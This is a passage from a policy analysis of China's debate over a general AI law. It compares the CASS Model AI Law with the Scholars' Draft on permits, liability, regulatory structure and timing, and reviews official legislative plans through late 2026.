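Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, pointed out that the Model AI Law overlaps with data protection law. Companies could fold some of the new duties, such as impact assessments and record-keeping, into work they already did. Dorwart expected more trouble from duplicate filings and security assessments, and from how the two laws divide responsibility. If a hospital hires a company to run the scan reader on patients' data, the company may be handling the data on the hospital's behalf under the Personal Information Protection Law, with the hospital mainly responsible. Under the Model AI Law, the same company is a provider with its own duties to assess, explain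 and audit. The hospital and the company would have to settle in their contract who pays when something goes wrong.

Zhou's account of version 2.0 proposes reducing personal information duties during the development of foundation models. That would help developers, but not the hospital and its supplier, whose problem begins when the system is in use. Cheng also reported in 2024 that companies struggled to tell model evaluations from ethics reviews and found some duplication between them, so the problem already existed under the current rules. Version 3.0 would require officials to check whether new and existing legal instruments fit AI's changing technology and risks. This might catch duplicate assessments, but lawmakers would still have to decide which one to drop.

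## The dispute over permits, a single regulator and the timing of an AI law

Zhou Hui proposes that lawmakers pass a general AI law soon, require permits for listed products and put one national office in charge. The Scholars' Draft (学者建议稿), by other Chinese scholars, also proposes a general law, but without new permits or a single office. Zhi Zhenfeng, at the same institute as Zhou Hui, would leave the general law for later.

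### A general law without new permits

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) published the Scholars' Draft, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, on 16 March, a month before version 2.0 of the Model AI Law. Its seven drafters come from seven institutions, none of them CASS. They include Cheng Ying and Han Xuzhi, who contributed to the same 2024 symposium as Zhou Hui.

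The case for their approach is that officials rarely know which AI systems will prove dangerous before anyone has built them. A permit system makes companies wait while officials guess, and small companies can least afford to wait. The Scholars' Draft would let companies build and launch, then put heavy duties on the systems that matter most, which it calls critical AI. Article 50 covers:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure;
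- AI that greatly affects people's life, freedom or dignity;
- foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use;
- other cases named in laws or administrative regulations.

Developers and providers of critical AI would have to set up a security unit, publish the contact details of a responsible person, write an emergency plan and assess risks at least once a year. If critical AI harmed someone, the provider would be liable unless it could prove it was not at fault. For other AI, the provider would be liable if it had failed in its duties under the law.

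Cheng told Global Times that the EU's AI Act sorts AI into four risk levels and bans some uses, while the Scholars' Draft regulates only critical AI. In fact, the draft also puts duties on ordinary AI, though most of the burden falls on critical AI.

### Narrow rules first

Zhi argued to *Legal Daily* in July 2026 that China already has experience with small, quick rules that each target one problem, such as recommendation algorithms or the misuse of face recognition. He said industries use AI so differently that a law covering all of them could end up as a set of vague principles. Meanwhile, he argued, lawmakers can learn from court judgments, local legislation and trial rules.

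Zhi would have lawmakers pass a general law once they understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how the existing rules work in practice. These are sensible conditions, but he does not specify how much understanding is enough. Because the technology changes every few months, an official who wanted to delay the law could always say that lawmakers need to learn more.

Zhi also wants regulatory sandboxes, tolerance for mistakes made while innovating, and clear responsibilities for developers, providers and users. Zhou Hui's team proposed much the same. The two disagree mainly about the form and timing of the rules.

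Dai Xin of Peking University, interviewed alongside Zhi, wanted lawmakers to focus on a top-level framework that settles who decides what and by which procedure. His position is a little closer to Zhou Hui's. The English excerpts in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) run Dai's and Zhi's answers together, so Dai's framework reads as part of Zhi's argument.

### Permit before development, or duties after designation

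The two drafts differ less than their reputations suggest.

| | Model AI Law 1.0 | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Anything on the negative list, before development (Articles 23 and 24) | Only where another law or administrative regulation requires one (Article 49) |
| Check before launch | Security testing, plus a security assessment for listed AI | Risk assessment by every developer and provider (Article 42) |
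| Filing | Unlisted AI, within 10 working days of launch | Critical AI, within 7 working days of notice that it is critical (Article 53) |
| Presumed fault | Any developer or provider that failed in its duties (Article 66) | Providers of critical AI (Article 85) |
| Top fine as a share of last year's revenue | 4% | 5% |

Wang and colleagues, some of whom helped with version 3.0 of the Model AI Law, call that law "centralized, precautionary" and the Scholars' Draft flexible. The quoted description fits the Model AI Law's permit system, but their comparison exaggerates the difference between the two drafts. They contrast the Scholars' Draft with pre-approval for all AI, which the Model AI Law does not require. They also write that companies would have duties only after designation, overlooking the risk assessment in Article 42.

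The Scholars' Draft is stricter on liability than the Model AI Law in one respect. Under the Model AI Law, a patient harmed by a faulty diagnosis tool may have to show that the company failed in its duties. Under the Scholars' Draft, the patient would not have to show this if the tool counted as critical AI.

In medicine and transport, the drafts would often have the same result. Article 72 of the Scholars' Draft requires anyone using AI in medical services to hold the licences that other laws prescribe, and Article 75 requires licences to test, launch or operate driverless vehicles. The drafts differ mainly on foundation models, which have no sector of their own. Zhou Hui's proposed regulator could put large models on the negative list, and a company would then need a permit before training one. Under the Scholars' Draft, the company would train, assess and launch the model, and would register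 it only after officials declared it critical.

Those officials would first have to know that the model existed. The Scholars' Draft has no general filing requirement, and the CAC's registry covers services offered to the public, so a powerful model that a company kept for its own use could go unnoticed.

Article 95 leaves an even larger gap by excluding free and open-source AI from the law altogether. At a press conference on 31 July 2026, Jiang Yi, spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, said that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had released open-source models with around a trillion parameters. Jiang also said that Chinese models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide, according to TMTPost in *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). Models of that size are obvious candidates for critical AI under Article 50, yet Article 95 would exempt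 them when their makers give them away. The law would still cover a company that sold access to the same model.

Permits have the opposite weakness, because a regulator deciding whether a company may start development has no finished system to examine. This is probably why the permit requirements in version 1.0 cover staff, procedures, premises and funds. Meeting them shows that the applicant is well organised but reveals little about what the model will be able to do.

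Both camps are currently arguing from plausible scenarios, and good incident records would help to settle the dispute. The case for permits would be stronger if most serious harm came from products that officials could have recognised beforehand, such as diagnosis tools. If it came from unexpected uses of general models, a regulator would do better with fast designation and the power to suspend a service. Article 43 of the Scholars' Draft would start such a record by requiring companies to report major incidents.

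The evidence favours sector permits in sectors that already have them, and some form of advance notice for the largest models.

### One national office or several agencies

Version 1.0 would create a National AI Office to coordinate and supervise AI regulation, so that several agencies would not compete over the same companies. In DigiChina's 2023 forum, Mingli Shi doubted that an office would be enough, because data protection enforcement had remained scattered.

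Shi therefore set two conditions for the new office. Lawmakers would have to give it concrete powers to investigate, regulate and enforce, and limit the powers of existing agencies with a stake in AI. Otherwise it would become another competitor to those agencies and might struggle even to coordinate them.

Version 1.0 partly meets the first condition, since its regulator would write the negative list and issue permits. The second is much harder for scholars to arrange, because the CAC, the industry ministry and the market regulator already have powers over AI companies, and an academic draft cannot make them give any up.

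The Scholars' Draft avoids that dispute. Under Articles 58 to 60, each State Council department would supervise AI in its own field, and a national mechanism would coordinate them. This works well enough for a surgical robot or a loan model, but badly for a foundation model that companies use in both medicine and lending, because the draft gives the task of identifying critical AI to "the State" without naming a department. The developer of a large model could receive notices from several departments or none.

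Qiheng Chen asked in the same forum which AI harms are so new that existing agencies cannot deal with them. The best answer available is the harms from foundation models, and these justify a smaller office than the one Zhou Hui's team proposed. The smaller office could supervise large general-purpose models and leave hospitals, banks and cars to the agencies that already know them.

Meanwhile, lawmakers are giving AI powers to existing ministries one sector at a time, and each such law adds to the powers a future AI office would have to take back. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which went to the NPC Standing Committee in August 2026, would have the police ministry lead in drafting the detailed rules on traffic violations by driverless cars, according to *People's Daily* in *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (2026).

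Evidence of duplicated work would strengthen the case for one office. Researchers could count how often companies file the same information with two agencies, and how often the agencies give conflicting instructions. If both are rare, a coordinating committee may be enough.

### A general law now or later

The CASS Institute of Law is itself divided over the timing of an AI law. Wang Yi, an editor at the institute, argues for a single dedicated law in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026). Wang Yi's survey of the debate places Zhou Hanhua on the other side, citing a 2024 article that favours issuing quick, lower-ranking rules first. Of the four people at the institute whose views on timing are best documented, two want a general or dedicated law and two would start with narrower rules.

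Wang Yi thinks scholars are stuck weighing safety against efficiency and innovation, and would make trust the law's stated purpose. People use an AI service and share data with it when they trust it, and companies invest when they trust the rules to stay stable. In Wang Yi's view, piecemeal rules undermine this trust because they overlap and define the same terms differently. The dedicated law would set a few lasting requirements on data security, explanation, responsibility and discrimination, and regulators would update the technical details.

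Wang Yi is also wary of permits, and describes strict prior approval as what regulators resort to when trust is missing. But the article proposes compulsory filing for high-risk algorithms, with officials assessing whether the algorithms are fair, safe and explainable. If officials could refuse a filing after that review, the filing requirement would in effect be a permit requirement.

The complaint about inconsistent definitions is a good reason for a general law. The argument from trust is weaker, because Wang Yi offers no evidence that people trust AI more in countries with a single AI statute. The proposal to relax supervision for companies that score well on trust could also reward a popular but unsafe product, because trust would be measured partly through user surveys.

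Recent court cases give some support to both sides. In *Surge in AI-related court cases*, Phoebe Zhang (2026) reports experts' warnings that the lack of a unified framework is hampering the legal system's response. But in her main example, a court resolved the dispute under ordinary employment law. A financial technology company in Hangzhou told a worker that AI could replace him, then dismissed him after he refused a demotion and pay cut. The court ruled for the worker because cutting costs with AI was not the "material change in objective circumstances" that the law requires. It also offered the judgment as a model for later cases, which is how Zhi expects courts to help. Counting the cases that judges could not resolve under existing law would be a better test.

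Driverless cars show how long the sector-first route can take. Wang and colleagues trace it from Beijing's road-testing rules of December 2017, through Shenzhen's local legislation of 2022, to a national pilot in November 2023. The bill of August 2026 has a chapter on these vehicles and would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for violations committed while the car is driving itself, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The cars would also have to pass a test on traffic rules and be registered before using public roads. The process produced precise rules, but took almost nine years to reach a first reading.

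Zhi's hopes for local legislation are harder to support. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the state news magazine *Outlook*, made a similar case, describing local AI laws as scouting the way for later safety rules. But when Wang and colleagues looked at such laws in late 2024, they found that most repeated existing provisions and promoted local industry. Lawmakers can learn little from laws like these, though newer ones may be bolder.

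### What the official plans say

The State Council's legislative work plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law among the bills to send to the NPC Standing Committee. The Standing Committee's own 2024 plan was vaguer and called for preparatory work on projects about the "healthy development" of AI. In 2025 the State Council dropped the bill from its plan and referred more generally to legislation on AI's healthy development.

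Lawmakers also added AI to the revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026. Zhi calls the addition a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI. That is generous, because the clause creates no permit or filing system and mostly commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethics rules and strengthening risk monitoring.

On 11 May 2026 both bodies published new plans. The State Council called for faster "comprehensive" legislation on AI's healthy development but, unlike in 2023, did not promise a named bill. In the same passage it called for faster rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, so Zhou Hui and Zhi could each find support there. The Standing Committee again placed AI among its preparatory projects, with research and drafting to proceed quickly and a review to follow if circumstances allowed.

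Officials have since repeated the request. Jiang promised in July to speed up the AI law. The NDRC gave a similar message about "basic, comprehensive" legislation at a briefing on 3 November. Caixin covered the briefing in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) and noted that China still had no national law specifically on AI. That week Liu Taizong of the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the national prosecution office, also spoke of the AI law as still to be advanced, according to China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth* (2026).

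The Standing Committee still had no AI law among the bills for its August session, which ranged from medical insurance to water, according to *People's Daily*'s *全国人大常委会法工委通报拟审议的法律草案情况* (2026). On 6 November it ratified a treaty to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. However, the government does not appear to have published an official draft of a general AI law by early December 2026.

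### Has the Model AI Law influenced any of this?

The Model AI Law did not put an AI statute on the agenda, since the State Council's 2023 plan came out before version 1.0.

The best documented link is that government advisers helped draft version 2.0. But the rival group had connections too. Global Times reported that everyone who wrote the Scholars' Draft had taken part in legislative work before. Officials could also have read both drafts without using either.

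Similar wording would be poor evidence that either draft influenced an official AI bill, because Chinese drafters borrow from the same statutes. Both drafts grade AI by its importance to the economy and society and by the harm it could cause, and Article 21 of the 2021 Data Security Law grades data in nearly the same terms. The Scholars' Draft's top fine, 50 million yuan or 5% of revenue, matches the one in the Personal Information Protection Law.

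Zhou Hui published an article on comprehensive AI legislation (人工智能综合性立法及其实现) in late 2025, and the State Council's plan also used the word "comprehensive" the following May. Nothing on record connects the article to the plan, and the word is an ordinary term for a broad statute.

The rules for driverless cars also resemble Zhou Hui's permits, since a car must pass a test before it may use the road. The Scholars' Draft would require licences for these cars as well, and ordinary cars already need registration.

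If officials adopted a negative list of AI products that need permits before development, that would be much better evidence of the influence of Zhou Hui's team, because the Scholars' Draft deliberately leaves out such a list. Officials could still have arrived at the idea on their own, since Chinese law already uses a negative list for foreign investment.
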